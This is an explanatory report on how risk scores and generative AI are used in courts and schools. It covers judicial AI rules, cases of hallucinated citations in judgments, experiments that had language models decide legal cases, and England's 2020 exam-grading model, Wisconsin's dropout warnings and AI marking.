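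More powerful methods don't necessarily predict better from the same few facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the evidence that machine learning beats older methods at predicting crime as mixed, perhaps because age and criminal history contain few complicated patterns. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. But they tested only one model, now far behind the best, with one set of instructions and without the police officer's account that the judge had read. The result is a reason for caution about using a chatbot in place of the PSA, but it doesn't show how well current AI could do with a full case file.

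Any new system will have the same measurement problems. Even with a better model, no one can observe what a jailed person would have done if released. The model may also learn from arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in research that uses missed court dates. Someone will still have to choose the level of risk that justifies detention, however accurate the model is.

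The Dane County trial's design would also work for newer AI, since a clerk can withhold a language model's report in odd-numbered cases as easily as a printout. The trial assigned cases for 30 months and planned to follow people for another two years. That was reasonable for a fixed formula with nine inputs, but a provider might replace a modern AI model several times before such a trial produced its first full results.

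## Generative AI in the work of judges

Unlike a risk score, which gives a judge one number, generative AI can be used for almost everything a judge does. It can transcribe a hearing, summarise the file, look up the law, draft the reasons and propose who should win. Each use is closer to judging than the one before, and courts' rules differ mainly in how far along this list they let judges go.

Many judges started using generative AI before they had any rules for it. In late 2023, UNESCO surveyed judicial staff in 96 countries. According to UNDP, 44% already used AI tools at work, only 9% had received training or guidance from their institution, and 73% wanted mandatory regulation. The survey is at best a rough guide to judges' use of generative AI. It included prosecutors as well as judges, and while UNDP refers to AI tools generally, DCAF's *Artificial intelligence and access to justice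 in fragile and conflict-affected situations* (2026) describes the 44% as users of ChatGPT in particular.

*Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), by CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, reports an October 2025 survey of whole court systems. Of 33 respondents from member states, 46% confirmed that their courts used generative AI. Respondents mostly mentioned summaries and other editorial help, and none reported using generative AI to estimate legal outcomes numerically.

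### Five uses, from transcripts to verdicts

Transcription is the task furthest from judging. A missing "not" in a witness's answer could still decide a case, but anyone who doubts the transcript can check it against the recording. HMCTS (2026), which runs the courts in England and Wales, is exploring AI for transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation.

Summaries and chronologies are harder to check because the model selects what to include. At two minutes a page, a judge would need ten hours to read a 300-page file, while checking a 40-entry chronology against the pages it cites might take one hour. That check would reveal a wrong date, but not an important letter that the model left out. CEPEJ wants judges to verify that a summary is faithful to the original, which, taken literally, would require reading the whole file.

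Using generative AI for legal research adds the risk of hallucination, where a model invents something and presents it as fact. A judge can catch an invented case by looking it up, but a real precedent that the model failed to find is much harder to notice, especially if the lawyers on both sides missed it too.

Writing reasons tests a decision, even one the judge has already made, which is why South Africa's Constitutional Court has called it "a discipline which curbs arbitrary judicial decisions". A judge who can't explain a conclusion may change it, but a fluent draft from a model can hide the problem. If the model also proposes the outcome, the judge is like an admissions officer who sees the score before reading the application.

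### Where the rules draw the line

UNESCO launched its AI guidelines for courts and tribunals in December 2025. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that they contain 15 principles, while Vellum's *Legal decision-making and the responsible use of AI in Africa* describes an earlier draft with 13. UNESCO accepts AI as a support tool but not as a substitute for legal reasoning. It offers the principles as a benchmark for national rules, so most of the detail depends on each country's courts.

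The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales calls its approach to AI "cautious but positive" in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026. According to *England*, a Scottish Legal News summary of the statement, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. The judge responsible for a case must review, verify and approve any AI-generated material, and remains fully accountable for it. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no access to the web. These restrictions protect confidential files, but they also prevent the tools from checking citations online.

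The ban on AI displacing a judge's reasoning is broader than a ban on AI determining outcomes. It would probably also prohibit a judge from deciding a case alone and then having a model invent the justification.

CEPEJ recommends introducing generative AI in three phases, starting with administration and moving closer to judging only after a positive evaluation. Its guidelines and the English rules compare as follows:

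| Use | England and Wales | CEPEJ |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | In pilots | First phase, if not done live |
| Summaries and chronologies | In pilots; the judge verifies the result | Chronological indexes in the second phase, summaries of judgments and appeals in the third |
| Legal research | Guidance from 2025 warns against it | Third phase |
| Drafting | AI may not displace the judge's reasoning | Routine orders in the second phase; drafts that apply case law only in highly standardised procedures |
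| Proposing an outcome | AI may not determine it | Never binding; a person analyses the case and decides |

According to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, the warning about research comes from the judges' separate guidance, which also accepts that AI can help with summaries and administrative tasks. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Its high-risk class covers systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. This would normally include a legal research tool but not a transcription tool. A tool that summarises cases is harder to classify because choosing which facts to include involves some interpretation.

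CEPEJ also wants judges to be free to refuse AI suggestions altogether and never to have to justify departing from one. This removes the pressure that the university's officers would feel if only their overrides needed written reasons. But a court that never records why judges reject a tool's drafts will take longer to discover what is wrong with those drafts. An anonymous fault report could provide most of that information without making judges defend their decisions.

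CEPEJ suggests trying generative AI first on simple claims that depend entirely on documents, such as payment orders and standardised fines. Cases that involve children, fundamental rights or loss of liberty need full human intervention, with generative AI limited to technical support.

Some of CEPEJ's reasons for these limits may not last. It advises against using generative AI for new legal questions partly because such systems lack an "intrinsic understanding" of what is true. That argument weakens as models improve. Its reason for keeping constitutional questions with human judges is more likely to last. Those questions concern how citizens have chosen to govern themselves, so CEPEJ would leave them to people even if a machine could answer them well.

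Other countries emphasise different safeguards. Paraguay's Supreme Court limits AI to a supporting role and requires disclosure when it influences judicial processes, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*. India's Supreme Court has declared that a human must be in the loop at every stage, but detailed regulations are still under discussion. In July 2026, South Africa's judges resolved to finish a policy that would separate administrative from judicial uses of AI. Mawson (2026) reported in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* that the policy was still unfinished in October, although one judge had already used ChatGPT to reconcile car payments.

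All these rules depend on a distinction between supporting a judge and replacing one. The distinction is clear when AI produces a transcript but much less clear when it drafts a judgment, because a judge can sign the draft and be responsible for every word without having thought through any of it.

### FJL v TGO and the case that didn't exist

South African courts faced this problem in *FJL v TGO* (2026), a High Court case about a divorced father who had agreed to pay for his two children's private schooling. He fell behind with the fees and in November 2025 asked a court to move the children to a cheaper school. An acting judge, a lawyer temporarily appointed to the bench, refused and ordered that the children stay where they were. In March 2026 the same judge ordered that this decision take effect while the father tried to appeal.

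Shortly before three judges heard the father's challenge to the March order, his lawyers submitted a list of errors in the judgment behind it. The other side agreed that the list was accurate, and a senior law librarian confirmed it. The court counted 11 discrepancies, although its table has 12 entries. Eight entries are real cases with a wrong or conflicting reference, and three are faulty quotations, including passages taken from other judgments. The remaining entry is *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, a case that doesn't exist, which the acting judge had cited in five paragraphs.

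The judgment attributed some of the references to the mother's barrister, but both legal teams agreed that the barrister hadn't supplied them. The false attribution caused her considerable distress, which shows that a mistake in a judgment can also harm people who are not parties to the case.

All three judges dismissed the father's appeal, but for different reasons. Judge Wright, with Judge Mahosi agreeing, found the March order correct on the facts and declined to discuss AI. Judge Opperman wrote separately about the errors and thought AI was the most plausible explanation, certainly for the *Lubbe* reference. Opperman made no finding that the acting judge had used AI, because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to respond.

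Opperman's best-known sentence, "Judicial authority must remain human, accountable and transparent", is therefore one judge's view, not a ruling of the court. Opperman based it on section 34 of South Africa's constitution, which gives everyone the right to have a court or another independent tribunal decide their legal disputes. Opperman would have found a breach of that right if a machine had clearly been the true decision-maker. Satterthwaite (2025), the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, likewise argues that the right to an independent tribunal requires access to a human judge.

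Opperman also objected that people must be able to find and check the law that a court applies to them, and nobody can check a case that doesn't exist. The same would apply if a human had invented *Lubbe*.

Holding the judge accountable was harder than the rules on AI suggest. The South African constitution provides a way to remove permanent judges but not acting ones, and an acting judge who does the job badly is usually just not appointed again. Opperman instead referred the matter to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers and keeps its authority over them while they sit as judges. A rule that judges remain fully accountable for AI-generated text needs a body like this to enforce it.

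### Should a false citation undo the ruling?

India's Supreme Court took a much stricter line in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), decided four weeks before *FJL v TGO*. A company tribunal had opened insolvency proceedings against a firm that had guaranteed another company's loans, and the tribunal cited six judgments in its ruling. Three of the citations matched no judgment, and the other three attributed paragraphs to real judgments that didn't contain them. The bank's lawyers hadn't supplied the citations, so the tribunal had apparently found them itself. An appeal tribunal then repeated them and upheld the ruling.

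The Supreme Court held that a ruling based on hallucinated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not those precedents affected the result. It set aside both rulings without considering who should have won, and sent the case back to the first tribunal. The parties had to start again 22 months after the original decision.

| | Errors | Effect on the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *FJL v TGO*, Wright and Mahosi | Not discussed | The order was correct, so it stood |
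| *FJL v TGO*, Opperman | Serious enough to refer the acting judge | Opperman applied real law to the facts afresh and confirmed the order |
| Supreme Court of India | Hallucinated precedents, for which it declared zero tolerance | Both rulings set aside, whatever the right result |

The Indian rule is a strong deterrent, but the parties bear the consequences of the tribunal's mistake. The rule would have left two children in *FJL v TGO* unsure of their school in the middle of the year. It also gives a losing party a reason to search a sound ruling for one false citation. Opperman's approach is fairer to the parties when the appeal judges have all the evidence. It works less well when someone has to hear the witnesses again, in which case sending the case back makes more sense.

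A later South African case shows that a ruling with a false citation may fail for another reason. In August 2026 a commissioner who handles employment disputes let six former Post Office workers pursue unfair dismissal claims, relying on a judgment that didn't exist. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the Labour Court criticised the commissioner for apparently using AI without checking it. But the court treated the ruling as void because the Post Office was under a form of insolvency protection that barred the claims. A correct account of the law from either a person or a machine would have prevented the mistake.

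### Finding out who did the reasoning

The errors in *FJL v TGO* came to light because the father's lawyers checked every citation. A parent without expensive lawyers might never have found any errors. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* argues that this right is difficult, if not impossible, to enforce, because South African judges deliberate in confidence and nobody can demand to see how they drafted a judgment.

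Courts could automate much of this checking. CEPEJ recommends software that validates citations against official databases and warns about anything it can't verify. Such a tool would probably have flagged *Lubbe* immediately and caught most of the wrong references. With access to the full text of judgments, it could also have checked the quotations against it.

Accurate citations don't show that a judge did the reasoning. A model could produce a judgment with no false references, and a busy judge could sign it after a quick look. Invented cases are useful evidence of careless AI use because they are easy to see. As models invent fewer cases, the same carelessness will become harder to detect.

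Disclosure rules such as Paraguay's help only if the judge knows that AI was used. In July 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool. Both judges had issued their orders before their offices completed the usual checks.

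Opperman found no reported case from the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia in which a judge had handed over legal reasoning to generative AI. Neither judge admitted to doing so in the American letters, which is consistent with this finding. But the absence of reported cases is weak evidence, since the public learned about the AI use only because the drafts contained conspicuous mistakes and a senator asked questions.

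Keeping a record would be more dependable. A court could store the judge's own note of the outcome and main reasons, written before any AI draft, together with the draft and the final version. The note could stay confidential unless a disciplinary body needed it. The record would also protect honest judges, who could show that they made their decision before the AI draft was written.

### Clerks, arbitrators and consent

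Judges relied on other people's drafts long before language models existed. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls assisting an arbitrator in 1999. An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whom the parties to a dispute appoint instead of going to court. Milo wrote the first draft of the decision from the arbitrator's views and instructions, and the arbitrator then restructured and edited it. When the losing company learned of this from the bill, it accused the arbitrator of delegating the decision to a clerk.

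South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the complaint. The parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work, which could include writing a first draft under the arbitrator's direction. The arrangement was acceptable because they had consented to it and the arbitrator had formed a view before the drafting began.

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator, initially for construction disputes that can be settled from documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it. The system first assesses the claims and drafts a decision, then a human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs it.

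This human arbitrator faces the same risk as any reviewer who sees the machine's answer first. Consent makes the risk easier to justify, because companies can weigh it against a cheaper, faster decision and can choose a conventional arbitrator instead. Consent is a weaker justification if a large contractor puts the AI arbitrator into a standard contract that a small subcontractor has to accept to get the job.

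Consent is also largely unavailable in public courts. The father in *FJL v TGO* chose to go to court, but the children didn't, and a criminal defendant never does. A court that wanted to use AI drafts on the same basis as the arbitrators would have to let either side refuse them without having its case delayed. Otherwise a family that needed a quick decision before the school year would have little real choice.

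### Language models as judges

Researchers have tested how language models decide cases by giving them materials from earlier experiments with real judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a fictional appeal based on a real war crimes case. In the appeal, a military chief had supported an army that attacked civilians. The legal question was whether he could be guilty of assisting its crimes if his support wasn't specifically directed at them.

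In the original experiment, Spamann and Klöhn gave half the judges a precedent that pointed towards upholding the conviction and the other half one that pointed towards overturning it. They also varied the defendant, who either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or mocked the court and showed no remorse. His character was legally irrelevant to the question.

The judges gave less weight to precedent than the law required and tended to favour the sympathetic defendant. Law students in a later version of the experiment followed precedent more closely and were less influenced by sympathy. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, behaved like the students. Posner and Saran got largely the same result from other models, and instructing GPT-4o to decide like a federal judge didn't make it do so.

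Most judges rarely hear war crimes appeals, so Posner and Saran tested a more routine case in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). They used GPT-5, OpenAI's latest model at the time, to repeat an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. In the case, a passenger was badly injured in a car her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law limits such compensation to $250,000 and Nebraska law has no limit, so the judge's choice between the two laws changes her compensation by $500,000.

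The experiment had eight versions, which combined three variables:

- **The court's own rule for choosing a law.** A Wyoming court applies the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to mean the state where both people lived.
- **The location.** Either the accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
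- **Sympathy.** Either the passenger or the driver had the more appealing life story.

The judges had 50 minutes, both sides' arguments, and the full text of every case and law cited. They reached the result the researchers considered correct only 52% of the time, while GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached it every time. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic person. Only older models without step-by-step reasoning did slightly worse than the judges.

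A score of 52% is about what judges would get by choosing between the two possible answers at random, but the average alone doesn't show that they did so. A judge who always applied the law of the state where the accident happened would average 50%, being right in every Wyoming version and wrong in every South Dakota one. That judge would be consistent but would be ignoring the court's own rule. Posner and Saran describe the rulings as seeming rather random, but they also discuss other explanations.

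### Is following the law more strictly a merit?

GPT-5 would appeal to the injured passenger because she could learn in advance which law applied, and the answer wouldn't depend on which judge she got. If judges really choose almost at random in a case this simple, a different judge could change her compensation by $500,000.

The Wyoming and South Dakota versions test slightly different things. Wyoming's rule has one answer once everyone knows where the accident happened, so a judge who departs from it is probably making a mistake. South Dakota's "most significant relationship" standard leaves room for judgment, even if precedents point to the state where both people live. Posner and Saran accept that judges who chose differently under this standard may have been using the discretion it gives them rather than breaking the law.

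Legal realists, who study how judges actually decide cases rather than how they are supposed to, argue that judges sometimes depart from a rule for moral or practical reasons, and that this helps the law develop and remain acceptable to the public. If they are right, an AI model that never departs from the rules could harm the rule of law.

In *FJL v TGO*, the mother had to show "exceptional" circumstances for the March order. Judge Wright wrote that the word needn't mean unusual, since parents often bring complaints like hers. He read it as sufficiently important to the children. Judge Opperman thought this reading conflicted with a higher court's precedent, but found the father's conduct unusual enough to satisfy the stricter meaning. A model that followed precedent as GPT-5 did would presumably have adopted Opperman's reading. Some lawyers would call that the better judgment, and others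 would say Wright's reading does more for children whose problems are serious but common.

The realist argument defends Wright much better than it defends the judges in the war crimes experiment. Wright published the reason for departing from the usual meaning, so Opperman could answer it and a higher court can correct it. A judge who quietly favours a remorseful defendant but writes an opinion about precedent hides the real reason, so later courts can't discuss it. This doesn't develop the law, and it is a clear advantage that a defendant's remorse doesn't affect a model's decision.

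The experiments also leave out much of what judges do. Participants in both received settled facts and chose between two legal answers. The judges in *FJL v TGO* first had to work out from conflicting accounts whether the father had engineered the school crisis, whether he could afford the fees, and how much a move would hurt the children. A perfect score on the choice between Kansas and Nebraska is weak evidence of the ability to decide such questions. All eight versions also came from a single dispute.

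Consistency can also hide errors. If every court uses the same model and its interpretation of a new law is wrong, the courts will all agree and nobody may notice, whereas appeals would expose the disagreement among 61 judges who misread the law in different ways. Earlier models weren't reliably consistent either. Posner and Saran cite an experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some models, including GPT-4o, changed their answers to identical legal questions in up to half of cases. Those models are now old, so courts should repeat the test on whichever model they plan to use.

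Judges would keep most of the benefit without giving the model the decision if they decided first, wrote a short note of their reasons, and only then had the model point out any rule or precedent that the decision seems to contradict. They could then correct a slip or explain the departure openly. In the car accident case, this could alert a judge who had overlooked Wyoming's rule, while a judge with a considered view of the "most significant relationship" could keep that view.

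Neither experiment shows whether this would work, because the judges had no help from AI. The English pilots have examined how reliable AI outputs are and how much human checking they need. CEPEJ recommends that courts compare work done with and without AI during its second phase. It mentions efficiency as the purpose, but courts should measure the quality of decisions too.

The car accident case would suit such a trial because its materials already exist. Researchers could randomly assign judges to work alone, to see an AI memo before deciding, or to see one afterwards. Some of the memos should contain a planted error, such as a misquoted precedent or South Dakota's standard in a Wyoming case. Researchers could then test whether accurate memos help judges follow the law more closely and whether judges still notice when the AI is wrong.

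## Grading, admission and monitoring in schools and universities

The EU's AI Act classes much of the software that evaluates students as high-risk, along with software that helps judges apply the law. Although a wrong grade rarely takes away anyone's freedom, it can keep a student out of a university course or a career, and schools grade nearly everyone.

### Four high-risk uses and a ban

The high-risk uses in education are deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating what students have learned, choosing the level at which they study, and monitoring them for cheating during tests. They cover public and private institutions, from early childhood to adult education. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

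| Use | High-risk | Outside the high-risk use |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Software that assigns children to state schools | A chatbot that answers questions about entry requirements |
| Evaluating learning | Software that proposes marks for tests that count towards a final grade | A pronunciation tool that teachers don't use for grading |
| Choosing a level | A tool that recommends beginner or advanced classes, or a special education programme | A tool that suggests courses to students based on interests they enter themselves |
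| Detecting cheating | Software that analyses faces, keystrokes and screens during an exam | Software that checks submitted homework for plagiarism |

Software that evaluates learning is high-risk only when the assessment is summative, meaning that it counts towards a grade or qualification, rather than formative, meaning that it helps the student improve. The same software can do both. A learning assistant that gives pupils feedback after each unit is high-risk if teachers also use its reports to decide grades at the end of term. Because the classification depends on the use the provider intended, a teacher could start grading with a feedback tool that nobody had tested for that purpose.

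Some grading software can claim an exemption. A program that averages marks a teacher has already given qualifies because it performs a narrow procedural task. A program that flags a teacher whose marking has suddenly become harsher can qualify because it only detects a pattern, as long as a person then investigates. School assignment software can't use these exemptions, even if it mechanically applies rules about addresses, siblings and free places, because the Commission counts applying those rules as profiling.

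Since February 2025, the Act has banned emotion recognition in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a school may not use webcams to estimate which pupils are bored.

Education authorities were using statistics to judge students long before the Act. England's exam grades in 2020 and a dropout warning system in Wisconsin show what can go wrong.

### England's 2020 exam grades

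In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, had to find another way to award GCSEs, which students usually take at 16, and A levels, which universities use to choose applicants. The government wanted the overall spread of grades to be similar to earlier years.

Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have achieved, and for a ranking of the students within each grade. By early June, schools had submitted more than five million grades and rank positions. The grades were generous, and would have raised the share of A-level results at A*, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day.

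Research suggested that teachers rank students more accurately than they predict grades, so Ofqual built its model around the rankings. As Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains, the model predicted a set of grades for each school and subject. In simplified form, it worked like this:

1. Look up the school's past results in the subject.
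2. Adjust them if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous students had.
3. Use the result to predict how many students at the school would get each grade.
4. Hand out those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

Suppose a school has 30 history students. Their teachers rank them and propose six A*s, nine As, nine Bs and six Cs. Based on past results, the model predicts three A*s, six As, nine Bs and 12 Cs. The students ranked fourth to sixth drop from A* to A, those ranked 10th to 15th drop from A to B, and those ranked 19th to 24th drop from B to C, so 15 of the 30 students lose a grade. None of them did anything to cause this, and the fourth student could not have earned an A*, however good their work, unless the teachers had ranked them higher.

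The method is unreliable for small classes. If three students took music last year and four the year before, their results are almost useless for predicting how this year's five will do. Where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting both current and past students, the model therefore gave more weight to the teachers' grades. This was statistically reasonable, but those grades were generous, so a student in a class of five could keep an A that an equally good student in a class of 30 lost. Small classes are more common in private schools.

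When A-level results came out on 13 August, almost 40% of grades were lower than teachers had proposed, according to press reports that day. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of grades were the same as the teachers' or within one grade of them. Both figures can be true, as in the history class, where half the students lost a grade but every result was within one grade of the teachers' proposal. A student who needed an A for a university place could lose the place because of a one-grade drop.

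Ofqual had a reasonable defence of the model's accuracy. In tests on 2019 data, the model predicted more than 90% of students' grades to within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, which Ofqual considered broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary marking. But an ordinary exam grade depends on what the student wrote, and a second examiner can reread the script.

In 2020 there were no exam scripts, and students couldn't appeal directly. Their schools could appeal mainly on the grounds that somebody had used the wrong data or made a procedural error. An appeal could correct a mistyped rank but not the rule that turned ranks into grades. A panel that wanted to give the fourth history student an A* for excellent essays would have had to take one from another student or abandon the prediction for the school. So many grades were lowered that individual hearings couldn't have finished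 before universities filled their places. Ofqual offered exams in the autumn, which was too late for most courses starting that year.

The problem was foreseeable for some schools. A correspondent warned that the model would "significantly penalise fast-improving schools" in an email released under freedom of information rules and published in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021). Adjusting for students' earlier exam results wouldn't help a school that had recently hired much better teachers.

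On 17 August, Ofqual dropped the model. Students received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records.

The model's worst failures under the European guidelines were in human oversight and accountability. Teachers supplied the data, but nobody could use evidence about an individual student to change a result, and the appeals couldn't provide redress. The model did better on transparency, since Ofqual published the method and had chosen it partly because it was easy to explain. Ofqual's analysis also found no evidence of bias against demographic groups, but it didn't address the unfairness of limiting students' grades by how earlier students at their school had done. Publishing the method and finding no evidence of demographic bias were therefore not enough to make the system acceptable.

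Only human-in-command oversight worked, because people could still abandon the whole system. Doing so put students with cautious teachers at a disadvantage, since some schools had graded more generously than others. Ofqual had tried to prevent this problem.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) from 2012 to 2023. DEWS estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time from more than 40 facts, including test scores, family income, race and the size of the school. It then labelled the student's risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high. School counsellors mainly used these labels to decide which new high-school students to look at first.

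DEWS predicted on-time graduation fairly well. It scored 0.80 on the accuracy measure used for pretrial bail tools, above the range for those tools. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 215,000 students and found that nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk. Even so, just under 70% of the students labelled high-risk also graduated on time.

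Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below a cut-off to find out whether the labels helped. DEWS labelled students high-risk if their predicted chance of graduating, plus a small margin for error, was under 78.5%. Students at 78.4% and 78.6% are practically the same, so any sudden difference in their graduation rates is probably an effect of the label.

Moving from the moderate-risk to the high-risk category raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6, so the data are also consistent with no gain. A gain of five points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The comparison covers only students near the cut-off, so it can't show whether a warning helped those at much greater risk.

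Perdomo and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 schools in three Midwestern states. After a year, slightly fewer students were chronically absent, but the trial found no effect on its other measures, such as suspensions and low grades.

An accurate warning may not help if nobody does anything useful with it. Wisconsin recommended that schools look at high-risk students first. However, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no set instructions for acting on the scores and didn't systematically record what they did. A counsellor might have arranged tutoring for one student and a single conversation for another, and the state couldn't have learned which worked better.

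Schools may also have learned little from the scores that they didn't already know. Perdomo and colleagues built a second model that used only facts about students' schools and districts. They compared the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, because DEWS gave about that share the high-risk label. Of the students chosen by the model with individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen by the school-based model.

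That difference hardly matters if the help works equally well in both groups. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so 11% is 7,150 students. Help that raised each student's chance of graduating by five percentage points would produce about 360 more graduates from either list. The school-based list needs much less personal data and makes it easier to spend money on things that benefit a whole school, such as smaller classes. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts.

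The main drawback of a school-based list is that it overlooks struggling students in successful schools. Nobody has tested whether help would work equally well in both groups. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the result to places such as New York City, because it depends on how sharply Wisconsin's districts are divided by wealth.

DEWS had a fairness problem that its overall accuracy did not show. Its scores were too low for everyone, but more so for white students. Among students who really had an 80% chance of graduating, white students scored about 35% and non-white students about 60%. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore have helped white students before non-white students at the same risk.

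Former students interviewed in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) objected to labeling students high-risk. Kennise Perry, who thought her schools had probably considered her high-risk, said, "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them". Such a label may be worth some stigma if it gets the student a good tutor, but not if it brings no help.

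A similar system in Europe might not be high-risk under the AI Act. The Commission's draft doesn't count learning analytics that track students' progress and give teachers insights as high-risk, because they generally don't determine a student's educational path. If counsellors used the same scores to put students in easier classes, the system would come much closer to choosing a student's level, which is a high-risk use.

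### Whether a machine can be the only marker

In England, AI can't be the only marker for a regulated qualification. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person", and that the rule also applies when a school or college does the marking. Ofqual updated its policy on AI in July 2026, but BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* says its approach "remains the same". Exam boards can still use AI to check human marking. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent ban, although the GDPR may restrict fully automated grading that has serious consequences for students.

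New Zealand gives automated scoring a larger role. Its qualifications authority, NZQA, has used it since 2025 in a writing test that forms part of the national literacy requirement. NZQA's *AI Marking* reports that in a pilot with about 35,000 responses, the machine and the human markers agreed about 80% of the time on whether a student had passed. NZQA told RNZ (2025) that human markers would have agreed with each other just as often.

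An 80% agreement rate still means about 7,000 disagreements in the pilot, so NZQA doesn't rely on the machine near the pass mark, where it is less accurate. In May 2025, people marked responses close to the boundary and any that the machine flagged as uncertain. They couldn't see the machine's score, and their mark counted if the two differed. NZQA's *May 2025 Automated text scoring results* reports that people marked 20,128 responses, over 36% of the total, so the machine was apparently the only marker for most of the rest.

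This division of work is sensible because a small error matters most near the pass mark. It helps less when a student's excellent but unusual essay gets a very low score with high confidence. Having people mark a random sample of the clear fails would show how often that happens. An independent review of the system came out in August 2026. In its comments in NZCER's *ATS Model Review Report* (2026), NZQA says the findings reinforce its confidence that agreement between machine and human markers doesn't differ substantially by gender, ethnicity or socioeconomic group.

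The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a test of three leading AI systems, including the versions of Claude and ChatGPT current in April 2026, on more than 750 psychology essays. The systems gave the same degree class as the human examiners 35% to 65% of the time. They tended to mark the best essays too low and the weakest too high, and gave extra credit for length, varied vocabulary and complex sentences.

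The two results aren't directly comparable, because agreeing on a pass or fail is easier than agreeing on one of several degree classes, and examiners often disagree about essays. Newer models may also do better than those from April. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association, an industry body, cites a project with more than 91% agreement across tens of thousands of responses, but it doesn't name the project or describe the test. It makes a fair point that human markers get tired and drift from the standard, so AI doesn't have to be perfect to improve marking.

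Agreement with human markers is also an incomplete measure of quality. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson (2026) argues that exam boards need evidence that marks reflect the skills the exam is meant to assess. If strong students usually wrote longer essays, software that rewarded length would agree with human markers fairly often, until students found out and padded their work. The agreement rate from the trial would then no longer show how well the software marks.

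Requiring a teacher to approve each mark may not solve this. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this on 1,339 Greek teachers. Each received one student's work with a deliberately wrong mark of five out of ten. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that AI had. According to Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), when the mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from AI ended up 22% further from the right mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. For example, if teachers left a colleague's harsh mark one point too low on average, they would leave the AI's about 1.2 points too low. When the mark was too generous, its supposed source made no difference, so in this experiment the extra deference to AI only hurt students.

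New Zealand's human markers avoid this problem by marking separately. But the Ofqual paper, as quoted by Wonkhe, concludes that a proper human review of every response leaves "no efficiency gain". A school that saves a lot of time with AI marking should therefore be able to identify the work that no person has properly reviewed.

AI marking could also make it easier for students to challenge their grades. In England and Wales, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints, can't overrule a university's academic judgment. Wonkhe points out that this protection assumes an expert has formed a view of the work. The OIA can investigate whether a lecturer did so or only approved an AI-generated mark, because that is a question of fact. Universities that want to keep the protection have good reason to record how their staff reached each mark.

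### Monitoring exams and detecting AI text

Robin Pocornie, a Black student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, took exams at home in 2020 with software that monitored her through a webcam. She complained that it repeatedly failed to detect her face until she shone a lamp on it. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume discrimination, so the university had to prove otherwise. In October 2023, after considering further evidence, the institute concluded that the university had not discriminated by using the software, but had discriminated by handling her complaint carelessly.

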